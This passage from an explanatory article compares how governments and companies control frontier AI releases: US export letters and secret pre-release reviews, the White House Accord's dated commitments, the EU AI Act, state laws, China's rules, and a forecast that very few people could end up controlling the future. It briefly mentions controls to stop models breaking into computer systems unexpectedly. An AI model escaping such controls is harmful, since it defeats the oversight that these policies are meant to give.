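The process is legally voluntary, but every laboratory now knows what happened to Fable 5. A company that declines a review risks officials hearing about a flaw from someone else after the launch.

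Much of the technical work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. When legislators asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed Fable 5 itself, he said that the department does such assessments at the centre. The people who test models and the bureau that can restrict them are therefore in the same department, run by the secretary who signs the letters. Testers who thought the secretary had overreacted would have to contradict their own boss to say so.

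Britain's AI Security Institute could have provided a second opinion, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until the US government had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, "because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have agreed. It had let the institute help test Fable 5 before the June launch but didn't give it the newer Mythos 5.1.

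The British institute can't block anything, and laboratories have always given it access voluntarily. It is valuable because it answers to a different government and publishes much of what it finds. A short wait would do little harm, but if the wait regularly lasts until a model is already in use, the request will have reduced the number of people who know about a model in time to object.

### The White House Accord

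On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. It has no legal force. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some dates, which Reuters lists:

| By | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
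| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies announce anything by the December 31 deadlines. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the last check is a committee of its own board. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who sits on that board. If the auditors do their work well, more people will know about a dangerous model, but none of the published commitments gives an auditor or an official the power to stop it.

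Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" and in October put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, as Gizmodo reported. Clayton answers to the president, and much of what an intelligence chief learns stays secret. His appointment therefore adds another official to the group making decisions about frontier AI without making those decisions much easier for outsiders to scrutinize.

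### Europe, the American states and China

The table compares the main government powers over frontier models by who uses them and who can object.

| Power | Can it stop a model? | Who uses it | Who can check its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Yes, within hours | The commerce secretary | Congress, and courts on narrow grounds |
| Pentagon supply chain designation | Only in defence work | The defense secretary | Federal courts |
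| US review before release | Not formally | Officials chosen by the administration | Hardly anyone, while the framework is secret |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | The European Commission | The EU's courts |
| California's SB 53 | No, but it allows fines | The state's attorney general | State courts |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes, for public services in China | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | In practice, more senior officials |

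The European Union has the nearest thing to a published procedure for stopping a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can then restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a laboratory with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. The company can appeal.

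In early December these powers were only four months old, too new to show how firmly the Commission will use them. They also cover only the European market, so a laboratory that lost it could still sell everywhere else and use the model for its own research in California. On paper, though, the act involves far more people in decisions than Lutnick's letter did. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it, anyone can read it, and judges can overturn a decision made under it.

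California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require laboratories to report risks and incidents to officials. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, so fines alone are unlikely to determine what a company does. A state law that required independent audits, like the California bill that OpenAI came to support, would let outsiders see a company's internal records. Auditors could warn officials earlier than a quarterly summary does, but they would need an additional power to delay a release.

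In China, the state's hold is broader and harder to see. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt research and internal use, a gap they share with most Western rules. But Chinese officials do not rely on these rules alone. Founders of Chinese laboratories probably all remember that in November 2020, regulators stopped the share listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech.

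Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek is therefore less secure than his shares suggest. Party and state officials could overrule him, and he could not expect a court to restrain them. They could also tell DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai to stop publishing their weights, so the strongest open-weight competition to the closed American laboratories depends on one government continuing to allow it.

### The laboratory heads ask for rules

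On 30 November, the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits that would bind everyone. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a new model speeds up AI research, and Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence. Anthropic had already said in June, in the statement that announced the loss of Fable 5, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

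Some critics think the laboratories are really asking for protection from competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted to frighten governments into writing rules that suited it. The simplest reason for suspicion is that the fixed costs of compliance are a heavier burden for smaller companies. If auditors, lawyers and test staff cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

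The suspicion is more justified for some rules than for others. SB 53 avoids much of the problem by exempting smaller companies. Amodei's waiting period would slow the leader most, since a company that is behind has no frontier model to hold back, so it would be a poor way to protect a lead. The secret review framework, which came from the administration Sacks served in, fits the critics' complaint best.

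Hundreds of legislators in Congress would vote on a statute, but a badly written one could still concentrate power by giving a single official the right to license every frontier model. An executive who makes a reckless decision now controls only one laboratory, while a licensing chief who made one, or who did favours for the president's friends, would affect them all. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would reduce that danger, and the Fable 5 order had none of these.

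### A forecast of very few people

In November 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, published estimates that put the chance of fewer than 25 people ending up in control of the future at about 23%. Routes to that outcome involving only company leaders account for about 8%.

The figures are largely one author's judgement. No statistical record exists for an event of this kind, and small disagreements grow quickly when a forecast depends on several things all going wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover needs four steps. Three sensible people who had read the same evidence could give each step a 60%, 70% or 80% chance, and their overall estimates would be 13%, 24% and 41%.

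If 8 of the 23 percentage points of risk involve company leaders alone, the other 15 involve somebody else, either instead of those leaders or alongside them. By this estimate, moving decisions from a few executives to a few officials could leave most of the risk in place.
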